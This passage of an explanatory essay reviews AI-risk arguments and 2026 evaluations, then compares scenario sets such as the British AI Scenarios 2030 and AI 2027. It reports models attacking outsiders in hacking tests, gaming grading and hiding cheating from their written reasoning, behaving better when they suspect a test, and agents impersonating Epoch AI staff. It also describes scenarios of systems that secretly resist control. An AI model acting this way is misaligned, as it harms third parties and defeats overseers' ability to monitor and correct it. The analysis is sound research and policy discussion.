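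Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". The model often gave bad reasons for thinking its target was part of the exercise, and they never found it giving equally bad reasons for the opposite view. They think the motive was probably to finish the task.

This partly answers Whitby, who saw no reason to suppose that machines would acquire a motive to dominate people. Nobody had programmed Mythos 5 to harm outsiders, but it treated harming one as a means to an end. That is instrumental reasoning on a small scale, but it is far from a wish to rule anybody, since the model's only goal was to find the protected piece of data it had been told to find.

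The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, two other models in 7% or 8%, and the remaining four in at most 1%. Three of those four were newer Anthropic models, so developers may be able to fix the problem. Anthropic also found Mythos 5 to be an outlier and reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time, as Barnett and colleagues would predict.

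Severe cases seem to be rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no case as severe as four it already knew about, in which models had broken into outside systems during tests. But the first scan found possible signs of internet access in only about 2% of the records, and in most of the others the model probably had no chance to do anything similar.

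Google's results are also mixed. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that the company's new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests Google designed to tempt it, but that in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Earlier tests of Gemini models, in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, found misbehavior in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the testers pushed harder.

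Google also found that the grading in a small training run, unconnected with any product, had accidentally discouraged a model from writing about its shortcuts. According to figures from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's written reasoning, while signs of cheating in its answers rose by 26%. The share of cheating that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The training had taught the model to mention its cheating less often instead of cheating less, which is the kind of result Yudkowsky and Soares warn about. But Google found the cause, and the effect did not appear in a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning.

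An outside test that began in October 2026 went worse. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, the firm Trajectory Labs told agents running on Gemini 4 Argon to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. The agents tried to break into the website of the research group Epoch AI, and some posed as its employees. The firm suspended its safety tests on November 2. The agents were obeying the order never to give up, so the case shows that obedience can be dangerous, not that the machines had ambitions of their own.

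### From these models to superintelligence

Some models behave better when they suspect a test. The newer Anthropic models attacked outsiders less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognized alignment tests much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* describes the same problem at Google. It quotes Argon reasoning that if it cheated in a certain way, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model decided against cheating, but its reason might not apply when no researcher was watching.

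Suspicion can also inflate the results, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would never do to real people. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be higher than it would be outside a test.

Greater ability could also lead to more attacks. When Mythos 5 held back from an attack, it usually cited practical obstacles, not the harm it would do, and a more capable model with the same motives would face fewer obstacles. But other models mostly held back because they reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside their task, and greater ability wouldn't remove that reason.

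None of these models could have taken over the world, so none had to choose between obeying people and ruling them. A superintelligence would have options that no model has had in a test, and it might be trained differently. The 2026 cases make it harder to believe that machines will respect limits just because their makers want them to, but they can't show whether a superintelligence would try to rule people. Tests also become harder to interpret as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested.

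## Can people lose control without any machine rebelling?

People could lose control by handing over one decision after another, even if no machine ever tried to rule them. One argument for this is that competition will spread whichever AI systems are best at getting themselves copied. Another is that governments and companies will stop serving people once they no longer need them.

### Selection without biology

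The argument about copying comes from the director of the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, begins with three conditions for natural selection that he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
- Retention: each new generation resembles the one before.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

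These conditions don't require genes, so products can meet them too. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for faster rivals, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

AI systems also meet the conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new ones from the designs and data of old ones, and customers want more copies of some than of others.

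Hendrycks expects the systems that spread to be selfish. He uses the word for any behavior that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose an office has two AI systems. It can easily switch one off, but the other runs the payroll, and nobody would get paid without it. When the office cuts costs, the payroll system survives, although it never tried to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and gives a subtler example of an AI that helps people build cleverer AIs that they understand less well.

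The pressure to give up control comes mostly from competition. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its own not to get caught, the rival's AI has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies copy it. Companies also stop checking their AI after months without a mistake, because checking costs money. Governments face stronger pressure in war. Hendrycks imagines leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but a 100% chance of losing the war without them, and such leaders may well take the risk.

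Some invented numbers show how fast a trait could spread. Suppose 99 of every 100 AI sales agents obey the law and one merely avoids getting caught. If the number of cheats grows by 10% a month and the number of honest agents stays the same, the ratio of cheats to honest agents after *n* months is

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ.

This passes 1 after 49 months, so most agents would be cheats in about four years, though nobody had aimed for that.

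Evolution has sometimes produced kindness, but Hendrycks doubts that the same causes would protect people from AI. Animals that meet repeatedly can trade favors, but people could offer little to machines that outdo them at everything. Animals also help their relatives, and we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Cooperative groups can beat selfish ones, but a group of AIs might do better without human members.

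### Who does the selecting?

Philosophers Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* is that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many gentle, obedient dogs. They think Hendrycks shows that AI will undergo selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, and then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection in the wild. People decide which AI systems to copy and which to delete, so they can select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich don't claim this makes AI safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want dangerous machines.

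In the example of the sales agents, breeding could mean that inspectors find and delete some of the cheats every month. If they delete a fraction *c*, the number of cheats changes each month by a factor of

1.1 × (1 − *c*),

so the cheats die out once *c* is above about 9%. But suppose some cheats hide better and inspectors find only 5% of those. Their number still grows by 4.5% a month, and eventually nearly all the cheats are good at hiding. Breeding for honesty therefore works only as well as the inspectors can see.

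Boudry and Friederich argue that competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous, citing aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer. The airline Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988. But an unsafe airline kills its own customers, while an AI agent that breaks the law profitably harms other people, so its owner may be happy with it. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for AI only where customers bear the risk or regulators make the owner pay for harm to others.

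In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control the copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They argue that people could lose control even in breeder scenarios. Companies breed AI for intelligence, which might help it escape, whereas farmers breed animals for things like milk, which don't. And once anyone can download and modify a model, there are many breeders, some of whom will want systems that evade filters or attack people.

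Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people who select AI systems are still acting as breeders even when there are many of them, and that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The chess example is weak, because a chess program evaluates only moves on the board. His argument about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that rewrites its own code, is stronger. Müller and colleagues regard it as a step toward an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests used to select which versions survive.

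Everyone in this debate agrees that AI systems copying themselves without human control would be dangerous. Boudry expects some to escape human control eventually, through accident or deliberate release. Müller and colleagues warn that attempts to wipe them out would favor the ones hardest to kill, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Boudry instead expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping the defenders. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Müller and colleagues want people to keep absolute, central control over AI "reproduction". People have already lost this control over every model that anyone can download.

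Some selection among AI systems is almost certain, but whether it favors selfish ones depends on what buyers reward and what inspectors can detect. Hendrycks thinks the bad outcome is likely by default, but writes that people can still "escape and thwart Darwinian logic", partly by competing less.

### Why institutions have needed people

Jan Kulveit, who accused Barnett and colleagues of assuming that humanity will always coordinate badly, also worries about what happens if it does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. Kulveit's shorter version of the argument, in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, is that economies, states and cultures serve people mostly because people are useful to them, so we should expect them to serve people less once human thinking is no longer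 useful.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A company that wants to make money therefore usually has to pay workers and sell to consumers. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made states more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

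Culture has also depended on people. Songs, customs and beliefs have spread only when people paid attention to them and passed them on, and an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper, accepts that this limit would no longer apply once AI made human labor obsolete.

Kulveit and colleagues give one small example of culture spreading through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Users then found that other companies' models would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. No company had chosen this trait, but companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it, as Boudry and Friederich would expect.

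### A government that stops needing taxpayers

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, including $70 billion from taxes on wages and workers' purchases. Citizens demand better hospitals, which would cost $10 billion a year, and threaten a strike that would stop half of all work for a year. The strike would cost the government $35 billion, so it builds the hospitals.

Twenty years later, machines do most of the work. The government now raises $300 billion, but only $15 billion of it depends on workers. The same strike would cost $7.5 billion, which is less than the hospitals. The government is three times as rich, yet it has less reason to give in. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out small groups, such as power station engineers, who could still stop the machines.)

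Citizens wouldn't need wages if they owned the machines. Shareholders in the companies would get richer as the machines did more, and could vote at shareholders' meetings. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough, citing the English landed aristocracy, who started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud makes the same point about kings, who once owned everything and had absolute power but ended up as figureheads. Many people also own no shares, and those who do depend on courts and police to protect their property.

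The government could instead tax the machines and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not solve the problem. The income would keep people fed, but citizens who used to support the government would now depend on it, and the government could threaten to stop their payments.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on who should be liable for what AI agents do, relies on people continuing to elect representatives and regulate AI. Elections are a serious objection to the idea that people could lose control without a rebellion, because a government that loses an election has to leave office even if its voters pay little tax. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to decide less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The laws could become too complicated for anyone to understand without an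 AI's help.

A government that loses an election and refuses to leave also needs soldiers and police who will obey it. In August 1991, hard-liners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed. A government with mostly automated forces wouldn't face the danger of such a refusal, and it could use AI to find the organizers of a protest before the protest began. Automating these forces probably matters more than the lost taxes, because governments that hardly tax their citizens still have to fear an uprising as long as the people they would send to stop it can refuse.

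Machines loyal to citizens could warn them that they were losing influence, explain the laws and negotiate for them. Readers of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* disagree about whether solving the technical problem of alignment would be enough. It might be, if every citizen had a capable AI that put that citizen's interests first. But companies and governments would own most of the powerful machines, and an AI loyal to a company will advise it to replace its staff if that is profitable. Warnings also don't help much if everybody hears them but would lose too much by stopping first. Kulveit and colleagues think loyalty to an owner is not enough, but they do suggest giving people AI delegates.

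### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already depend less on their citizens' taxes because they have oil. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a real-world comparison. A government that doesn't tax its people gives them less reason to get involved in politics, and it can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

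*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Saudi citizens receive a lot from their government but can't vote it out, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues predict. They call it relative disempowerment when people stay well off but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when people can no longer meet their basic needs.

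Norway had been a democracy for generations when companies found a large oil field off its coast in 1969, and it still is one. The state saves its oil income in a public fund and spends only a few percent of the fund each year. Botswana, which has depended heavily on diamonds for most of its history, has held regular elections since 1966. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence 58 years earlier.

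Statistical studies differ on how common such exceptions are. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tends to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that it generally doesn't.

So a government can stay answerable to its people after it stops depending on them for much of its money, at least if strong institutions are there first. But Norway and Botswana are only partial tests, because both governments still need their people in other ways. Norway collects a lot of tax from wages, and both countries need human soldiers, police officers, teachers and doctors. Advanced robots could replace all these workers at about the same time.

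### Bargaining with machines that can manage alone

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued that people will keep their bargaining power if AI works alongside them instead of replacing them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines this hope with a standard model by the mathematician John Nash. Two parties can produce more together than apart, and they have to agree on how to divide it. If they have equal bargaining power, each gets what it could have had alone plus half of the gain from cooperating:

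people's share = *h* + (*T* − *h* − *m*) / 2,

where *T* is what they produce together, *h* is what people could have alone and *m* is what the machines could have alone.

Suppose people and machines could each produce 20 alone and 100 together. If they split the gain from cooperating equally, each side gets 50. Later the machines improve so much that the total is 1,000, but they could produce 960 without any help. People, who could still produce only 20 alone, then get 30. The economy has grown tenfold, but people get less than before because the machines would lose little if they stopped cooperating.

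People can also bargain by threatening to reduce what the machines could have alone, for example by cutting off their electricity. If that would halve the amount from 960 to 480, people's share rises to 270. Being able to switch machines off could therefore be worth much more to people than their labor. But the threat works only while it is credible, and a country that depends on its machines for food and defense may not dare to carry it out.

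The model applies only if the two sides want different things. The paper accepts that there would be no conflict if the machines shared human preferences perfectly. But the same formula would also describe citizens bargaining with a government or company that owns perfectly obedient machines, so obedience alone doesn't protect people who don't own the machines.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes a different assumption in several gradual scenarios, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Companies that replace their workers may run short of customers, and a country in turmoil may stop building data centers. Kulveit and colleagues think more and more of the economy might supply AI systems instead of people, which could make up for the lost customers. Even so, a long interruption would give people time to react.

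There is little direct evidence so far, and it concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users rated conversations higher when they had more potential for these effects. This is a difficulty for Boudry and Friederich because it suggests that people may sometimes breed AI for traits that weaken them.

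The study suggests how institutions might begin to drift away from people, although it doesn't test whether whole institutions do. If teams of people and AI do better than people working alone, the teams will take over important work, even if what they produce reflects human values less well.

### How long people keep their leverage

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment, but that people can still intervene, so they are describing a default rather than an inevitable outcome. The weakest part of their argument is the inference that governments will stop serving people once they no longer need them. Governments already pay pensions to citizens who will never work again, partly because those citizens vote. The strongest part is that the usual remedies depend on one another. Citizens would rely on the state to share out the machines'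 income, on elections to control the state, and on human officials and soldiers to respect the elections. If machines replaced the officials and soldiers, the other protections would be weaker too.

One country can't easily opt out by keeping people in charge, for the same reasons that one of two competing states can't easily refrain from building advanced robots.

The outcome may therefore depend on when citizens make their demands. They have the most leverage while governments still need their work, taxes and willingness to serve. They can use it now to demand, for example, limits on automated policing or a legal share in the machines' income. If they wait until machines do nearly everything, they will have much less to bargain with.

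## How are AI scenarios made, and which futures do they describe?

A government that wants to act while its citizens still have leverage must plan without knowing how fast machines will improve or how widely companies will use them. One way is scenario planning, or preparing for several plausible futures at once.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made the method known in the 1950s. RAND advised the US Air Force, and because nobody had statistics on wars between nuclear powers, Kahn wrote step-by-step stories about how one might start and what leaders might do next. He took the word "scenario" from the film business. Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell around 1970. His team described a future in which oil-producing countries forced prices up sharply, so Shell's managers had already thought about this when it happened in 1973.

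Wack insisted on separating what is already bound to happen from what is still open. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, he wrote, you can be sure that a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. A planner should put the flood in every scenario and vary only what is uncertain.

A forecaster might say there is a 30% chance that machines will do most office work by 2030. After enough forecasts like this, anyone can check whether events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. A scenario writer describes a world in which machines do most office work, without claiming how likely that world is. The writer explains how it came about and asks what a ministry would wish it had done earlier.

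### Thirty-two futures cut to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains each step of the method. British officials wrote these scenarios in 2023, in a hurry, for an international summit on AI safety that November, and more than 70 experts helped. They began with 27 open questions and grouped them into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter greatly and whose course is unknown:

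- how capable AI becomes
- who controls it and who can get access to it
- how safe it is
- how much people and businesses use it
- how far countries cooperate

Like Wack's flood, some things stayed the same in every scenario. For example, the most advanced models would keep improving for a few years, and a few companies would stay at or near the front.

The officials then gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, such as "more safe" and "less safe". That makes

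2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

possible futures, which is too many to write up. To cut the number, they checked every outcome against every other. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extremes, so there are 40 combinations to check.

One of the 40 is AI that is unsafe but widely used. The experts thought wide use fitted best with safe systems, because people and businesses are unlikely to trust unsafe ones. A planner who rejects this combination removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways.

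The method chapter doesn't list which futures the officials removed, but none of the final five combined poor safety with very wide use. One of their new scenarios in 2026 did. In that scenario, the leading AI system has learned to resist human control but hides this well, and governments in an arms race dismiss the warnings. The argument that people won't use unsafe systems works only if they can tell which systems are unsafe. A future that fails a consistency check may therefore still happen if the theory behind the check is wrong.

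The officials didn't treat the experts' views as strict rules either. The experts thought very capable AI would probably stay under the control of big companies, but one of the final scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, had highly capable models that anyone could download.

The checks left 13 futures, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. Those qualities are useful in a set of scenarios but have little to do with how likely each one is. The officials also left out any new action by the British government, so that ministries could test their own policies in each world. They chose not to include a largely pleasant scenario, though they say better futures are plausible, so the five stories are not evidence that AI is bound to go badly.

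The office also showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public. They preferred AI Disappoints, in which progress is slow and investors lose interest. One participant explained that in that scenario "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

### The 2026 set

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the first set in June 2026. Officials kept the five uncertainties, with small changes, and added a sixth, whether AI replaces workers or helps them. They had previously counted this as part of how much people use AI, but decided that the two could vary independently.

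Each of the six uncertainties now has a score from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale are the lowest and highest outcomes that the officials find plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems much better than those of mid-2026. The scores allow 15,625 combinations, but the officials worked from the old scenarios, rewriting them with new evidence and replacing one with a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth.

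The five scenarios follow three trajectories for capability: progress slows, continues or takes off.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Jobs lost to AI | Cooperation between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1: beats people at a minority of mental tasks | 4: defenders mostly keep up with attackers | 1: mainly junior and routine jobs | 3: rivalry, but no serious escalation |
| Open Frontier | 1: as in Slow Burn | 2: frequent attacks and some rogue systems | 3: many layoffs in the most exposed industries | 2: American and Chinese blocs |
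| Augmented Growth | 3: matches most people at most mental tasks | 5: systems generally do what operators intend | 2: many new jobs, stable unemployment | 5: allies share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | 3: as in Augmented Growth | 4: mostly safe systems, some serious misuse | 4: unemployment as high as in a recession | 1: most countries depend on foreign AI |
| Take-Off | 5: beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | 1: the leading system secretly resists control | 5: unemployment above recession levels | 1: an arms race |

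Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful pair to compare because their AI is practically the same. In both, it can do most of what a remote worker can, which makes it close to an advanced robot. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and firms mostly use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, an AI worker costs much less than a human one, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones.

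The officials think the same technology could lead to a boom with stable employment or to mass unemployment. This fits the different effects of factory robots in Germany and America, but the officials wrote the difference into their stories rather than deriving it from a model. Decisions also don't explain all of the difference. If a chip shortage protects jobs, that protection may end when companies build more chips. The officials warn that AI may stop helping workers in the long term, once laws and customs adapt.

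Each of the five scenarios ends with a short outlook to 2040, in which AI could take more jobs during the 2030s than it had by 2030. In Slow Burn this happens if companies overcome the obstacles to using AI, and in Augmented Growth if society stops insisting on human involvement. The scenarios could therefore describe the same change in work at different speeds, and Barnett and colleagues, who think full automation is inevitable, could accept all five on that point. The scenarios differ more deeply on who controls the machines and whether the machines obey.

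Only Take-Off has the highest capability score. The set contains no future in which AI beats experts at almost everything and either people keep it safe or countries cooperate to control it. The officials gave their most capable AI the worst scores for security and cooperation because they think that safety measures tend to lag behind capability and that very capable AI encourages arms races. They don't call a safer or more cooperative future impossible. Those scores are a reasonable choice for testing policies, but they mean we can't learn from the scenarios whether superintelligence would have to end in takeover. Even Take-Off stops before a takeover. By 2030 its leading system controls critical infrastructure and could do severe harm, but a threat to humanity's existence appears in the outlook only as the most extreme case.

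### Where the robots are

The Government Office for Science focuses mainly on software. Its scenarios treat understanding and handling the physical world as only one of several questions about AI capability, so robots improve when software does.

If progress slows, robots guided by AI do precise, repetitive jobs in controlled places such as factories. If progress continues, they can do some work around people and adapt to changing conditions, but they remain uncommon outside industry. In Take-Off, they handle complicated tasks in many industries, and some countries are developing drone swarms that can fight together without human orders.

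In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, many people who lose office jobs to AI therefore move into physical work. The new jobs mostly need skilled hands, physical presence or human contact, or are reserved for people by law. But manufacturing jobs are starting to disappear by 2030, and the officials think large-scale automation of physical work is increasingly likely to arrive by 2040 in both scenarios. They expect it to come later than the automation of office work because of its price, unsettled liability for accidents, and doubts about its reliability or safety.

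Their evidence on robots is thin. According to one short section, companies are deploying humanoid robots "broadly", but more conventional robots are expected to dominate in the near term. The set has no scenario in which software advances quickly while robots stay clumsy for decades, or in which cheap, capable robots arrive even though software has stalled. Either outcome would matter a great deal to a country deciding whether to train more nurses or more accountants.

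### Nine yes-or-no questions

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, arranges five scenarios on two axes. The first is whether progress is gradual or is made fast by AI systems doing AI research. The second is whether one dominant actor develops the most advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario has two endings, making ten in total.

| Scenario | What happens |
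|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and becomes useful but narrow |
| Big AI | A few companies sell very capable agents and gain great power |
| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident slows development |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete with state-backed projects |
| Take-Off | AI speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent |

Two axes with two values each make only four boxes, so some of the five scenarios have to share one. The axes only help readers place the scenarios, which came from nine yes-or-no questions that the Centre for Future Generations chose from a list of 25. These include whether AI has sped up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone knows how to align systems that people can no longer check, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement. The nine questions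 have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers.

The researchers discarded some combinations as contradictory. For example, if one American developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, the United States can't also be less than a year ahead of China. They discarded others that seemed implausible, such as an arms race between the United States and China before AI has greatly sped up AI research. They reasoned that governments wouldn't treat AI as such an urgent security matter without that acceleration. Rejecting this one pair of answers removes 128 futures, a quarter of the list.

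The second judgment is much more doubtful. The researchers would count it as an arms race if, for example, each government put more than $10 billion into a project to outpace the other. Governments can do that because they *expect* AI to speed up research, just as Dafoe argued that a government can change course today because it would lose a war in twenty years.

The researchers found a third kind of future plausible, in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They left it out because they thought policymakers would learn more from stories about misuse. So a future can be missing from a set because it is impossible, seems unlikely, or gives officials too little to act on.

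The Brussels researchers included job loss on their first list of 25 but dropped it because they thought it would largely follow from how well AI works without supervision. The British officials instead made jobs a separate uncertainty. This difference reflects the old argument about technological determinism. The German and American studies of factory robots support the British choice, but the Brussels choice could be right for machines that can also do the jobs displaced workers would move to.

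The two endings of Plateau show how much can depend on one technical result. In 2027 an imaginary company called FrontierAI trains a model with five times as much computing power as anyone has publicly used before. In the first ending, the new model is only slightly better, investment collapses, and people get used to cheap, modest AI tools. In the second, the training works, and a rival soon publishes a model nearly as good. A group of researchers breaks that model's safeguards within months, and criminals use the unprotected copies to attack companies and city governments. Nobody could control whether the training would work, but the rival could have chosen not to publish, and governments could have listened to calls for regulation.

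Politics matters more in Diplomacy. After the incident, either development continues slowly under control, in an ending called Licensed Utopia, or competition pushes companies and countries to speed up again.

The researchers also drew graphs of how much computing power developers would use in each scenario. They assumed this use would initially grow 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-Off, because those rates suited the stories. The graphs make the stories easier to compare but aren't evidence for any of them.

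The Centre for Future Generations decided not to give each scenario a probability, so that readers would take all of them seriously. But it concludes from the set that futures without great disruption are unlikely, which is itself a forecast. The British officials also decline to estimate how likely their scenarios are, but they expect a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI.

### One story with a fork in it

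The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows one future in detail through 2027, instead of surveying many. An American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, China steals one of its models, and each new system does more of the work of building the next. Then researchers find evidence that the newest system, Agent-4, has been deceiving them.

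A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the AI system. In one ending, they continue because China is only a few months behind. The AI systems become superintelligent, pretend to be loyal, and kill almost everyone once they no longer need people. In the other ending, the committee slows down, brings in outside experts, and builds a more transparent system that people can check. Humanity survives, though a very small group ends up with enormous power.

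The futures in *AI 2027* diverge when a committee decides whether to slow down. This decision is enough to separate them only because *AI 2027* also assumes that slowing down lets researchers fix the problem. A third ending, in which the committee slows down and the researchers still fail, would have made the decision look less powerful. *AI 2027* does not recommend the slower ending.

They have since changed their minds about the dates. When the story came out, the midpoint of Kokotajlo's estimate was already 2028 rather than 2027. In December 2025 the group published a new model that put full automation of programming several years later than their earlier model had, and in 2026 they moved their estimates earlier again. These revisions change when the committee would have to vote, but the choice would be the same. With more time, though, researchers might know better how to repair Agent-4,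 or China might be further behind or ahead.

### Futures that people would want, and a catalog

For *AI Pathways* (2025), the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in California, first asked which futures would be worth having and then what would have to happen to reach them. In one of its two worlds for 2035, societies build powerful AI tools for science, medicine and government but choose not to build general-purpose agents that act on their own. In the other, many separate groups develop technologies that protect people and spread power, such as better defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics.

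These two worlds differ mainly because their authors wanted to show different goals. Such descriptions are useful because people who have read only about disasters may not know what future they would prefer. But a pleasant and coherent description doesn't show that anyone could carry out the plan. The first world depends on companies and governments giving up the advantages of autonomous agents, a kind of restraint with few historical precedents.

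The physicist Max Tegmark offered the widest choice in *Life 3.0* (2017), a book that lists twelve possible outcomes:

| Outcome | How people and machines end up |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | They live side by side, protected by property rights |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society strictly, and most people approve |
| Egalitarian utopia | They share wealth, without private property |
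| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes little |
| Protector god | An AI quietly helps people, who still feel in control |
| Enslaved god | People keep a superintelligence confined and use what it invents |
| Conquerors | Machines take control and get rid of people |
| Descendants | Machines replace people, who see them as worthy successors |
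| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people, much as a zoo keeps animals |
| 1984 | A surveillance state permanently prevents superintelligence |
| Reversion | People return to simple technology |
| Self-destruction | People destroy themselves before anyone builds superintelligence |

Warwick's human pets fit Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, and Moravec's "artificial progeny" fit his descendants scenario. Tegmark's twelve scenarios describe lasting outcomes, so they are much better examples of several different ends than the British scenarios, which stop at 2030. But Tegmark wanted variety and a discussion about what people value. He gives no dates and hardly explains how the world would reach most of them, so his list shows only that people can imagine many ends.

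| Set | Futures | What mainly makes them diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Five | How fast the technology improves, then who has it and how they use it |
| Centre for Future Generations | Five, with ten endings | The speed and concentration of development, then single events and decisions |
| *AI 2027* | One, with two endings | A committee's decision, and the success of safety research |
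| *AI Pathways* | Two | The authors' choice of futures to aim for |
| *Life 3.0* | Twelve | The author's wish for variety |

Agreement between these sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people worked on several of them. Kokotajlo and one of his co-authors advised the Centre for Future Generations, which also used *AI 2027* to estimate the most computing power a company could have. At least two other experts advised both the Brussels researchers and the British officials. If several sets include an arms race or a system that hides its goals, they do so partly because their authors have been talking to one another.

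### Trying out a policy

Planners use scenarios mainly to stress-test policies, which means imagining a policy in each scenario to see where it fails. The Government Office for Science gives officials a grid with a column for each scenario. For each scenario, they ask what would make the policy easier or harder to carry out, whether it would have succeeded by 2030, who would gain and lose, and what they would need to change now.

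Suppose a government plans to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. A course costs £10,000 per person, and the government raises £3 billion a year for the plan from taxes on wages. The numbers below are invented, except for the share of people who find new jobs after losing theirs in the last two scenarios, which is half.

| Scenario | People needing a course each year | Share who find work | Total cost | Cost per person who finds work |
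|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 50,000 | 80% | £0.5 billion | £12,500 |
| Open Frontier | 200,000 | 80% | £2 billion | £12,500 |
| Augmented Growth | 100,000 | 90% | £1 billion | £11,100 |
| Transformation Economy | 1,000,000 | 50% | £10 billion | £20,000 |
| Take-Off | 1,500,000 | 50% | £15 billion | £20,000 |

The plan works in the first three scenarios. In the other two, it costs far more than the government has, and taxes on wages bring in less just when more people need help. Taxing company profits instead wouldn't easily solve the problem in Transformation Economy, because most of the profits from AI go abroad.

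The officials could keep the courses but change what they teach. Training in care or construction would be useful in every scenario until 2030, while training in managing AI agents would be much less useful if companies stopped wanting human managers. The government could also decide in advance to shift money from courses to income support if fewer than 60% of trainees find work within six months. It could look for another source of money before it needs one.

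To tell early whether Augmented Growth or Transformation Economy is coming, the officials could watch whether companies still require a person to approve the AI's work, how many beginners they hire, and how many suppliers sell the best systems. Test results for new AI models wouldn't show which future is coming, because the models are equally good in both.

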